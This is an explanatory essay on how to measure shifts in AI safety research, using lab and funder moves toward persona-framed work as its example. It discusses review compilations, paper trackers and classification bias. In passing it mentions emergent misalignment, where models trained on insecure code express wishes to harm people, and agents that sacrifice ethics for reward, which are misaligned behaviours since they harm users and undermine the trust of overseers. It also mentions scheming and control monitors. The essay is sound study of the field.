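# Measuring Shifts in AI Safety Research: Data Sources and Their Biases

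## What it means to say that safety research has shifted

Technical AI safety research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend and to limit the harm when they don't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes it as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and excludes policy research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, including staff from AI companies, government institutes and universities. Its definition is a reasonable starting point, though according to its glossary, other authors use the same words in different senses.

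In that glossary, alignment means creating or modifying an AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and control means monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. An alignment project might change a model's training so that it stops agreeing with whatever its user believes. A control project might build a second program that watches an AI agent and halts it when it does something suspicious. Other researchers write tests for dangerous abilities, or work out what the computations inside a neural network do (interpretability).

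Much of this work happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists dozens of other organisations, including nonprofits such as Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The labs pay for their own safety teams, governments fund their institutes, and philanthropies make grants to nonprofits and universities. For example, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out the questions the funder wants answered that year, together with a call for proposals. No single record covers all this activity, so anyone who wants to know how the field divides its effort has to combine partial records.

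### The running example

In the 2010s most writing about the risks of advanced AI used what can be called the maximiser framing, which treats such an AI as an agent that consistently pursues a goal or maximises a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes). Safety then means giving the agent the right goal or making it corrigible (willing to let people correct it or switch it off). A January 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes how early writers compared designs such as the agent, the genie that follows orders and the oracle that answers questions. In September 2022 a pseudonymous author, Janus, argued in the essay "Simulators" that language models like GPT were none of these. Such a model learns to predict text, and a good predictor can continue a story about a villain as readily as one about a saint. The model may have no goals of its own, even though the characters it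 produces do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an Anthropic research post, presents the current version of this idea, in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training on a large body of text, and post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. Persona-framed work is research that treats a model's behaviour as the expression of such a character and tries to map, choose or stabilise that character.

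The claim to be tested is that labs and funders moved toward persona-framed work between 2022 and 2026. People in the field readily make this claim. *Taking the Training Wheels Off*, a 2026 forum post, says that most researchers trying to align strong language models do so through personas. A commenter under the post finds it "a bit scary how much of alignment has bought into the idea", names Anthropic first, and contrasts the trend with the older aim of aligned goals or corrigibility. Another 2026 post, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, describes persona selection as apparently Anthropic's main safety plan. There are also signs of the shift outside the large labs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* presents an empirical agenda built around malicious personas, and an organisation called Resolution lists personas and character training as one area it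 plans to explore. None of these writers quantifies the shift. The two posts and the comment also argue that the approach will fail for superhuman AI, which gives their writers a reason to stress how widespread it is.

### Five things to fix before testing the claim

A research portfolio is how an organisation or a field divides its research effort among kinds of work at a given time. A portfolio shift is a change over time in the share of effort going to each kind, as distinct from growth in total effort. Testing for a shift requires deciding whose portfolio to examine, what unit to measure effort in, how to categorise the work, which years to compare, and whether the claim is about a share of effort or an absolute amount. If any of these is left unspecified, two people can correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same facts.

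"Labs and funders" is too vague a subject, because a field's portfolio can change even when no organisation changes its own. Suppose two labs have 100 safety researchers each, with 30% of Lab A's and 10% of Lab B's on persona-framed work, so the combined share is 20%. If Lab A triples in size while Lab B stays the same size and neither changes its mix, the combined share rises to 100 out of 400, or 25%. A new organisation with a persona agenda can have the same effect. Whether this counts as "the field moving" depends on what the speaker meant, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind. The remark about Anthropic's main safety plan has the further problem that it describes a plan rather than a portfolio. A lab could rely mainly on the character of its models for safety and still have most of its safety staff working on monitoring and dangerous-capability tests.

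A shift could be measured in people, money, computing power or papers. People are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time. Even within persona-framed work, these units can give very different results. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments that locate a trait such as sycophancy in a model's internal activations and turn it up or down, which a small team can do on an existing model with little computing power. They also propose adding stories about admirable AIs to the pre-training data, and a proper test of that can take a large training run. Three people doing the first kind of work might publish six papers in a year while ten people doing the second kind publish one. The first kind would then be far ahead in papers but far behind in people and computing power.

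Categories probably cause the most trouble, because whether research has shifted toward persona work can depend entirely on what counts as persona work. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* argues that nearly all current alignment techniques depend on good personas already present in the model, including prompting and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. By that definition, almost all the work in 2022 was already persona work, leaving little room for a shift. Shallow Review's category *Character training and persona steering* is far narrower, covering attempts to map, shape and control the personas of language models.

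Some projects are hard to classify even with a definition. One example is work on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained to write insecure code may express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain it through personas, saying that training on the sort of code a malicious character would write makes the Assistant more like such a character. The Center on Long-Term Risk also includes its work on the subject in its persona research. Schmidt Sciences instead lists the phenomenon under distribution shift, meaning a change between the conditions a model met in training and those it meets later, so a grant to study it could be counted in either category.

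The Schmidt agenda as a whole is just as hard to place. It cites Janus when it asks whether "goal" is the right concept for predicting what a model will do, and it asks how far better constitutions (written statements of how a model should behave) can reduce misalignment. A reader looking for the influence of "Simulators" could point to both questions. But most of the agenda concerns unintended goals, evaluation, and the oversight of systems more capable than their supervisors, which are all familiar topics to someone who learned the field through the maximiser framing.

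A source's taxonomy, the list of categories into which it sorts research, may also change from one year to the next. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus had three broad areas: risk assessment, development and control. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues added societal resilience as a fourth because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. If an analyst sorted projects by the 2025 list one year and the 2026 list the next, some projects would move into the new area and the shares of the old areas would fall, even if no researcher had changed what they worked on. This is called a series break, a change in how data are collected or sorted that prevents direct comparison of the numbers before and after it.

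*Taking the Training Wheels Off* compares current practice with that of 2018. A comparison over so long a span would mix any shift toward personas with the much larger shift toward language models as such. Starting in 2022 avoids some of this, but Marks and colleagues claim no originality for their model and credit a line of earlier discussions that begins in 2022, so a count of work in this vocabulary would start near zero. A rise from one project to ten is growth of 900%, but readers can learn very little from that figure about how the field spends its time. The last year also needs care, because a count made in mid-2026 covers half a year of output, much of it from work begun in 2025.

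That leaves share and level. The level is the absolute amount of a kind of work, and the share is that amount divided by the total. Suppose a field has 100 projects, of which 20 are persona-framed, and four years later it has doubled:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona-framed projects | 20 | 30 |
| All other projects | 80 | 170 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |
| Persona-framed share | 20% | 15% |

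The number of persona projects rose by half, from 20 to 30, but their share of the field fell from 20% to 15% because the number of other projects more than doubled. A persona researcher would see more colleagues, papers and money than before and could sincerely report a boom, even though persona work now made up less of the field. To keep a 20% share, the category would have needed 40 projects. The new share equals the old share multiplied by the category's growth factor and divided by the field's (here 20% × 1.5 / 2 = 15%), so a category gains share only when it grows faster than the field as a whole.

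Shares also add up to 100%, so if one rises, another must fall, and a claim of a shift ought to specify which share fell. Persona-framed work may have taken its share from maximiser-framed work, as the usual account implies, but it could just as well have taken it from interpretability or from older research on image classifiers. That would be a different change in the field's ideas.

With all five settled, the running example might become the claim that, between 2022 and 2025, the share of safety FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI spent mainly on mapping, choosing or stabilising a model's character rose by at least five percentage points. This claim is worth checking because it could be false. Other versions would be equally legitimate, and checking them could give different answers.

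### From effort to a number

Nobody outside an organisation can observe its research effort directly. Analysts rely on a number produced through several steps, each of which can lose or distort information about that effort.

1. Researchers do the work. Abandoned projects use up months of effort and may leave no trace, and people who split their time between safety and product work are hard to assign to either.
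2. They write it up. A team that adjusts a model's character for a product release may have no reason to produce a paper. Authors also choose their vocabulary here, so old work can reappear under a new name (relabelling).
3. The organisation releases it. The publication rate, the fraction of research on a topic that becomes public, can differ between topics and change over time, for instance when a lab decides that certain results would help its competitors.
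4. A search finds it. Coverage is the fraction of the relevant work that a source records at all. An archive of papers leaves out blog posts, and a search for "persona" misses an author who writes "character" while picking up studies of marketing personas.
5. Someone sorts it, either by hand or with a classifier, a program (now usually a language model) that assigns items to categories. A project on the internal representation of a character trait is both interpretability and persona-framed work, and many taxonomies allow only one answer.
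6. Someone counts it. One project may appear as a preprint, a blog post and a conference paper and so count three times, while a short note weighs as much as two years of work by a large team.

Missing projects don't distort a measured share if every kind of work loses the same proportion. They create a false trend when the proportions differ and that difference changes over time. Suppose persona-framed work makes up 20 of 100 projects in both 2022 and 2026. In 2022, half of the projects of every kind are counted, so the measured share is 10 out of 50, or 20%. By 2026, labs have started blogging about their models' characters, and three quarters of the persona projects are counted, compared with half of the rest. The measured share is now 15 out of 55, or 27%, a rise of seven points even though nobody has changed what they work on.

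A bias distorts comparisons between years less if it stays constant. If three quarters of the persona projects and half of the others had survived in both years, persona projects would have made up 27% of the count each time, which is too high but correctly shows no change. The ratio of persona projects to other projects in a count equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their survival rates (here, 20/80 × 0.75/0.5 = 15/40). If the ratio of survival rates stays fixed, it cancels when an analyst divides one year's ratio by another's. So a source with poor coverage can still be used to detect a shift if its coverage is poor in the same way every year. Sorting errors don't cancel like this, because a misfiled project is removed from one category and added to another.

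Five kinds of source provide evidence about the chain. Annual reviews of research agendas, such as the Shallow Reviews, show the sorting link, since their editors group public work into agendas. An agenda is a line of work with a common aim or method, often spanning several papers and organisations. Counts of conference papers and preprints show the search link, since they include whatever a query finds in an archive. Lab publication pages and research blogs show the release link, one company at a time. Grant databases come just before the first link, because they record money promised for future work. Job postings and staff counts come closest to the first link because they measure effort in people, although a posting shows only an intention to hire.

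## Annual reviews of research agendas

Annual reviews are an obvious place to test a claimed shift, because readers can compare two editions to see which headings grew. The comparison is risky, though, because the reviewers change how they search and how they define the headings each year.

Before 2022, a writer called Larks was already publishing such a list each year, the *Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, intended mainly for donors. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) summarises 24 approaches and took about 75 hours of work. Most rows in its table are an organisation or a single researcher rather than a topic. Anthropic's row lists about 35 technical staff (with a question mark) and three activities: interpretability, training a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and using language models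 to assist alignment research. Training a model to be helpful and honest could count as early character work and so belong in a 2022 baseline for the running example. But the row doesn't divide the 35 people among the three activities, so it doesn't show how many worked on that training.

### How the reviewers compiled each edition

The first Shallow Review, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, came out in 2023. Gavin Leech and a collaborator made it without pay. It included any agenda that Leech had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on. He didn't look for academics who describe their work in other terms, and he warned readers to expect more than ten inaccurate claims.

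For the second edition, Leech raised money on the crowdfunding site Manifund. He offered a minimal update for $8,000, which would pay for 80 hours of work. This version would reuse the old taxonomy and rely on readers to correct mistakes. More money would pay for more checking and a section on academic work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) was published on 29 December. The reviewers started from the previous list and spent about an hour on each entry. They also searched conference papers and the preprint archive arXiv, and read the top 100 posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. They included whatever seemed relevant to them.

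The third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), was a much larger project. Arb is Leech's research company. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which many of the entries list as a funder, paid for the work. The review's *Methodology* page describes the process in enough detail to follow.

The team first set a window from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. They then gathered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 safety researchers. They also added all Alignment Forum posts, all posts tagged AI on the related forum LessWrong, four other people's link collections, several conference pages and a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter. Meanwhile, they drafted a taxonomy from the 2024 list and the first papers they had found.

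The team collected about 300 links by hand, then built software that found some 3,300 candidate links. A language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones and gave the rest a provisional heading, but it made systematic omissions, so the team went through the remaining links by hand and reclassified them. They also asked a model to rebuild the taxonomy from the papers but weren't satisfied with the result. Team members divided up about 70 agendas, spent about two hours on each, and split or merged headings as they went. Ten friends in the field reviewed the draft of about 80 pages, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

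Some kinds of work were more likely to enter the pool than others. A paper on personas that used none of the three search phrases would still enter if one of the 120 researchers wrote it or somebody posted it on the forums. An academic outside those circles had to use one of the phrases. The method probably favors persona research, because much of it appears on forums and blogs. Eight of the 13 outputs on Shallow Review's web page for character training are posts rather than papers.

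The three editions differ in nearly everything that affects a count:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | about 200 | about 300 | about 800 |
| Time per entry | not stated | about one hour | about two hours |
| Main division | understanding models, controlling them, making AI solve the problem, theory | the same, plus safety by design | black-box and white-box methods, with further groups such as theory and evaluations |
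| Heading for character training | no | no | yes |
| Heading for model specifications | no | no | yes |
| Funding | rough estimates for many entries | publicly announced sums | names of funders, very few sums |

Black-box methods work on a model's behaviour from outside, and white-box methods examine its internals. This new division doesn't match the 2024 headings. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper that finds character traits in a model's internal activations, is listed under black-box safety because character training is listed there. Under the 2024 headings, it would have fitted either interpretability or activation engineering, which changes a model's activations to steer its behaviour.

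Most of the growth in links came from more thorough searching. The reviewers think the field grows by about 20% a year. At that rate, the 300 links of 2024 would have become 360 instead of 800, so about 440 of the 500 extra links came from the more thorough search. A topic that went from 10 links to 20 would have lost share, since it needed about 27 to keep up with the total.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One may still come, given the date of the 2024 edition, although a team member has said they are considering a continuously updated list instead. For now the series ends in November 2025, a year before the running example. The 2026 document by Bengio and colleagues can't replace a 2026 edition, because it sets out priorities instead of listing the year's work, and arranges many of them by development stage, such as specification, design and verification.

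### The "Model psychology" group

The 2025 edition lists five agendas under "Model psychology": model values and preferences (14 outputs), character training and persona steering (13), emergent misalignment (17), model specs and constitutions (11) and model psychopathology (9). Together they have 64 outputs, or 8% of about 800. The 2023 edition had no such heading, but that does not necessarily mean this work grew from nothing to 8% of the field in two years.

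The 8% figure counts some works more than once, because Arb Research allowed a work to appear under several headings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper, appears under four: character training, emergent misalignment, model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training) and the list of OpenAI's own outputs. Within the psychology group, this paper and two other works each appear twice, so the group's 64 listings cover at most 61 works. The total also contains repeats. The output counts under all the headings add up to 826, which suggests that "about 800 links" means listings rather than distinct works. The share is still 8% on that basis, but an analyst who removed repeats from the group and not from the total would get a figure that is too low.

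A larger problem is that the group includes work that isn't persona-framed and leaves out some that is. The reviewers describe the group as a collection of "things people happen to be doing". Its agenda on model values, which accounts for 14 of the 64 outputs, is based on the claims that coherent value systems emerge as models grow and that researchers should use utility functions to analyse and constrain them. That is close to the maximiser framing that persona-framed work supposedly replaced. Studies of how stories about AI in the training data shape a model's idea of itself are in a different group, "Better data", under the name hyperstition studies.

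The share therefore depends on which listings the analyst counts. Character training alone makes up 13 of 826 listings, or 1.6%. Adding emergent misalignment, model specifications and hyperstition studies raises the count to 45, or a little over 5%. All three figures come from the same edition, yet the lowest and highest differ by more than the five-point rise that the running example is meant to detect.

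Listings also don't measure effort or agreement. The character training list includes an OpenAI paper with eleven authors and a set of follow-up notes by the blogger nostalgebraist, and each counts as one output. Nostalgebraist wrote two of the list's 13 outputs and is also the only critic the entry names. Sparse coding (breaking a model's activations into interpretable parts) has 44 outputs, one more than all of iterative alignment, where the reviewers estimate that post-training teams employ the equivalent of over 500 full-time staff.

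### Re-sorting the earlier lists

Much of what the 2025 reviewers put under "Model psychology" was already in the 2023 list under other names. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, the 2023 list, also uses the phrase itself. Its entry on capability evaluations has a cross-reference to "Model Psychology", which it says relates to interpretability as psychology relates to neuroscience.

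The clearest case of a renamed agenda is model psychopathology. The 2025 entry defines it as finding interesting phenomena "like glitch tokens and the reversal curse". A glitch token is a string that makes a model behave bizarrely, and the reversal curse is the failure of a model that has learned "A is B" to infer that B is A. The 2023 and 2024 editions had an entry called "Eliciting model anomalies", which gave the reversal curse and SolidGoldMagikarp, a famous glitch token, as examples. The reviewers changed the name in this case, and researchers renaming their own work would add a further distortion.

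A fair comparison needs one rule for all years. The simplest is to take the definitions in the 2025 edition and ask where each older item would go:

| Work | Heading in the earlier edition | Heading by the 2025 definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse scaling, SolidGoldMagikarp, the reversal curse, out-of-context reasoning | Eliciting model anomalies (2023) | Model psychopathology |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Prosaic alignment (2023) | Model specs and constitutions |
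| *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* | Anthropic and New York University collaboration (2023) | Model specs and constitutions |
| Role play | Cyborgism (2023) | Character training |
| Sycophancy | Indirect deception monitoring (2023) | Character training |
| *Deliberative Alignment* | Iterative alignment (2024) | Model specs and constitutions |
| *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* | Activation engineering (2024) | Character training or activation engineering |

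Constitutional AI trains a model against a written list of principles, which the newer heading, character training, covers. "Cyborgism" meant building tools that let researchers think together with language models. Janus, who wrote "Simulators", was listed under it in 2023 and 2024 and under character training in 2025. Sycophancy moved because the reviewers once treated it as a sign of possible deception, whereas the 2025 definition of character training gives it as an example of an undesirable trait.

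*Deliberative Alignment*, an OpenAI paper on teaching models to reason about written safety rules, is the best evidence that the headings moved. The 2024 edition lists it under iterative alignment, with the note "Constitutional AI, redux", and the 2025 edition lists it under model specs and constitutions. This move would add one paper to the apparent growth of model psychology, even though the paper hadn't changed.

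By this rule, the 2023 list contains at least eight items that belong to the group (the first five rows of the table). Eight out of about 200 is 4%, so the share rises from 4% to 8% rather than from zero. Eight is a minimum, since it comes from a handful of entries. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* tests how far AI agents sacrifice ethical behaviour for reward. The 2023 reviewers put it under capability evaluations, but a reader could add it to the group because it arguably concerns model values.

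The 17 outputs on emergent misalignment account for about two of the remaining four percentage points. The reviewers call this a new agenda that quickly produced a stream of work, so that part of the rise isn't a change of label. But the agenda grew out of one surprising finding, and whether it counts as persona-framed work is disputable. Without it, the group has 47 listings, or just under 6% of the 2025 total. Four more items in the 2023 list would bring that year's share to 6% as well, eliminating the rise.

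Character training is the part of the list closest to persona-framed work. Its share rose from 1% in 2023 (two of about 200 items) to 1.6% in the later list (13 of 826). One more item in 2023 would have nearly erased that rise, so the numbers are too small to show a shift or to rule one out.

Re-sorting whole headings instead of individual works would misclassify some papers. Treating everything under "Eliciting model anomalies" as psychopathology would include a 2024 paper on evaluating unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and another on safeguards for models whose weights anyone can download. The 2025 edition has separate headings for both subjects. The editions also differ in how often an item can appear. The 2023 reviewers tried to list each work once, though they repeated some results on steering under two headings, while the 2025 reviewers openly allowed repeats. A proper re-sort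 would therefore take every link in all three editions, remove the duplicates, and have someone who can't see the year apply the same definition to each.

The new headings are still weak evidence of a real change. The team revised the structure partly to keep up with shifts in the field, and they presumably wouldn't have created a heading for character training if they had found only one or two papers on it. But they also chose to organise the list less around prominent people and more around types of solution. That choice alone would have split up entries such as "Cyborgism" and "Anthropic: Bowman/Perez", even if the research itself hadn't changed.

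### Errors and omissions

Soon after the 2025 edition appeared, a reader from the company AE Studio reported that the entry on its work gave invented titles for all three outputs, although the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critique that didn't exist, at a placeholder address. The reader suspected that a language model was responsible. The team replied that they had written the review themselves and had documented their use of models, which included extracting details such as titles from web pages. They have since corrected the entry. The false titles didn't affect the count, because they linked to three real works, but a classifier that sorted by title would have used false data.

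Some errors remain in the 2025 review. Two of its entries list the same paper on inoculation prompting, which means asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. One entry gives Nevan Wichers as first author, and the other, on synthetic data, gives Said Boulite. The synthetic data entry also credits a paper on unsupervised elicitation to different authors than the rest of the review does. Anyone removing duplicates by matching both title and author would miss these duplicates.

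Omissions can distort a trend more, because a single oversight can make an agenda with one researcher appear to have ended. Steven Byrnes studies how circuits in the brain produce social instincts, and in 2023 he was the only person listed under that agenda. The first version of the 2024 edition left it out. The reviewers restored it after Byrnes noticed, but an analyst using the first version would have recorded the agenda as ended while he was still working on it.

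Leech wrote afterwards that only one entry in the 2024 edition had needed notable edits, and called this evidence, though not strong evidence, that the rest was free of errors. That caution seems right, because Byrnes and the reader from AE Studio were both correcting entries about their own work, and a researcher who doesn't read the forums has little chance to do the same. Some errors also remain after a reader points them out. In 2023 a reader noted that a comment listed as a critique of one agenda was a summary of it, and had to repeat the point about the 2024 edition.

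The reviewers call their reviews shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the subjects, and they warn that the absence of a paper or a researcher means little. They use only public information and leave out misuse, policy and most work close to products. They also say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. The last two limits matter for the running example because they exclude unpublished product work on a model's character. The 2025 list covers Anthropic's account of the character it wants for its model Claude only through a post by Richard Weiss, an outsider who published a version of it.

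### Using the reviews

These lists are much better for dating a topic than for measuring it. Character training had no heading of its own in 2024 but had one by the end of 2025, so by then a group of well-informed generalists thought it distinct enough to list separately. The heading gives only the latest date for the topic's recognition and doesn't show when the work began. The cross-reference to model psychology came two years before the heading. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, got its own heading within a year of its first paper. The lists can also help date when work stopped, because the reviewers keep a section for organisations with no public output that year and a "graveyard" for agendas they know to be inactive.

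The reviews are also useful for finding people to ask. The 2025 entry on character training names Amanda Askell, Jack Lindsey, Sharan Maiya and others, and the entry on Anthropic lists a Character team under Askell and a "Model Psychiatry" team under Lindsey. Someone who wants to know whether Anthropic moved staff toward this work could ask those teams how many people they had in 2022 and where their current members worked before.

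## Counts of conference papers and preprints

The annual reviewers decided item by item what to include. A paper count applies one rule to every paper in a fixed collection, so other people can repeat the count and compare one year with the next. The rule still misclassifies some papers, possibly more in some years than in others.

### How to count papers

Someone counting persona-framed papers would first choose a corpus to search, such as the proceedings of a few conferences, all of arXiv, or a database that merges journals and archives. The corpus sets the denominator of every share and excludes anything that appeared elsewhere. For example, a conference count would miss most of the character training outputs in the 2025 Shallow Review because they are posts.

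Next, the analyst writes a definition that settles doubtful cases, such as a chatbot that plays historical figures or a paper on emergent misalignment that never mentions characters. The analyst then searches for keywords or runs a classifier on each title and abstract. People who can't see the classifier's labels should then label two random samples, one of papers it accepted and one of papers it rejected. Nearly all the rejected papers are irrelevant, but checking them is the only way to learn what the classifier missed. Finally, the analyst divides the number of papers found each year by that year's total and corrects for the errors found in the samples.

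### The conference tracker

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the main general conferences on machine learning. A tracker released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers they have accepted since 2019, excluding NeurIPS 2026. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash assigned each paper, based on its title and abstract, to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

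| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The tracker's builders describe this as a 25-fold rise in share, but the 2019 share is based on nine papers. The rise is 12-fold if measured from 2020 and just under nine-fold if measured from 2022, the starting year in the running example. All three increases are large, and the growth of the conferences doesn't explain them. If the share had stayed at its 2019 level, ICLR and ICML would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999.

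The builders haven't yet added NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, according to its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). They found similar safety shares at all three conferences, so the 8.3% share may not change much when they add NeurIPS. But the count of 999 will rise, so a chart of raw counts that treats 2026 as a complete year understates the growth.

The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains:

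| Subdomain | Papers | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biorisk | 3 |
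| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Three quarters of these papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the table mostly describes those two years. Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and scheming and deception grew from almost no papers. These changes are a portfolio shift in the sense used here, at least for the part of the field that publishes at these conferences.

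None of the 17 subdomains is for personas. A paper on training a model's character would probably go under alignment training, and one that locates a character trait in a model's activations would probably go under interpretability. Some work on emergent misalignment might go under model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result. The builders have released their code, prompts and results for each paper, so an analyst could add a persona category and rerun the classification. The new run should cover all 55,794 papers, because the model may have classified work on role-playing as general capabilities.

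Even a perfect rerun would have a weak baseline, because the tracker has only 48 safety papers for 2022. Each paper accounts for about two percentage points, so a five-point difference amounts to two or three papers. One persona-framed paper among the 48 would be statistically compatible with an underlying share anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. Pooling 2021 and 2022 would help a little, by raising the total to 79 papers.

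A conference count can miss much of the research on control. The tracker found nine control papers in eight years, whereas the 2025 Shallow Review lists 22 control outputs for a single year. The tracker's builders warn that their method leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up much of safety research. The tracker also assigns each paper to only one subdomain and has separate subdomains for monitoring and safeguards, which probably took some papers that the Shallow Review's reviewers would call control. Persona-framed work could be undercounted for the same two reasons.

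The tracker is also a poor guide to labs and funders. In a second pass, the builders searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and confirmed a connection for roughly 600. Five of nine papers had a confirmed connection in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations, even allowing for the builders' estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. An analyst can limit the count to papers with lab authors, but that leaves far fewer papers.

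### The Observatory's much larger count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts safety papers in a far larger corpus. It merges five sources, including arXiv and the scholarly database OpenAlex, and removes duplicates. Its public dashboard, the Research Almanac, uses only articles with an English title or abstract.

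ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their job in actual use "with minimal adverse side effects". This covers alignment, monitoring, robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, along with some research on user training and human-computer interaction. The definition normally excludes research agendas, theoretical arguments about what ethics an AI should follow, and most work on privacy. It would therefore include a method for giving a model a certain character, but probably not an essay about which character to give it.

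According to ETO's *Documentation* for the merged corpus, staff began building the classifier by reading the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marking each as relevant or not. They then wrote 83 rules that vote on whether an article concerns safety. Most rules check for words in the text or use the venue or publication year, and the rest depend on which cluster of similar articles a paper belongs to. The team used the votes to label training data, including 15,000 articles nobody had read, then trained a statistical model on that data. In testing, the model identified 79.8% of the safety articles (its recall), and 73.1% of the articles it flagged were about safety (its precision).

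ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles for 2018 to 2023, while the conference tracker lists 215 for 2019 to 2023. The first count is about 210 times the second, and the extra year explains little of the difference.

The number of safety papers in a corpus is the corpus size multiplied by the share classified as safety research. The tracker's share for 2019 to 2023 was just under 1%, and ETO reports a share of about 2%. The difference in share therefore explains a factor of about two in the gap between the two counts, and the difference in corpus size explains the remaining factor of about 100.

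ETO's latest figures allow a comparison of safety research with AI research as a whole over the same years. They don't include world totals, but the country figures imply them. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. For AI research as a whole, it lists 459,932 articles with a Chinese author, or 25%, which implies about 1.8 million.

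| 2019 to 2024 | Conference tracker | ETO | ETO divided by tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in corpus | 31,566 | about 1.8 million | 58 |
| Safety share | 1.9% | about 3.1% | 1.7 |
| Safety papers | 585 | about 56,000 | 96 |

Corpus size again explains most of the gap. The factor of 1.7 probably understates the effect of the definition, though, because the two corpora contain different kinds of papers. For example, about a tenth of ETO's AI articles are on medical applications, and if these seldom deal with safety, they lower ETO's share however broad its definition is. ETO's definition would also include many of the conference papers that the tracker classifies as explainability or fairness. To isolate the definition's effect, someone would have to apply both definitions to the same papers.

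The definition has a much larger effect on the trend. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports growth of 315% between 2017 and 2022, roughly a quadrupling. AI research as a whole more than doubled over the same years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so the safety share at most roughly doubled. The tracker's share tripled between 2019 and 2022 and has risen almost nine-fold since. A broad definition includes established subjects, such as robustness and explainability, which dilute the growth of newer ones. The claim that AI research has turned toward safety therefore has strong support in the tracker's data but only modest support in ETO's.

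ETO's successive editions don't form a consistent time series either. American authors appeared on 40% of safety articles in the edition for 2017 to 2022, 30% in the next and 21% in the latest. Multiplying these shares by each edition's total gives about 12,000 American articles, then 13,500, then 11,829. The last figure should be higher than the second, because the window moved forward a year and ETO's own table shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The data probably changed between editions. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information on authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields. Combining the three editions would show America's share falling by almost half, at least partly because of changes in the data.

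A third method is to follow citations. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026), Corm, a former quantitative trader, asked Anthropic's model Claude to find as many safety papers as it could, which produced about 350. Corm then collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude classified about 3,000 of these as safety research. The database now has nearly 4,000 papers. Corm warns that it favours subjects close to the starting papers and probably misses work from 2020 and 2021. Missing early papers would by itself make the number of papers appear to rise over time.

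### Why "alignment" is a poor search term

Machine learning researchers often use "alignment" to mean matching images with captions, sentences with their translations, or one model's internal representations with another's. A search for the word counts these papers, which have nothing to do with human intentions, and misses safety papers that use terms like "jailbreak", "backdoor" or "circuit" instead.

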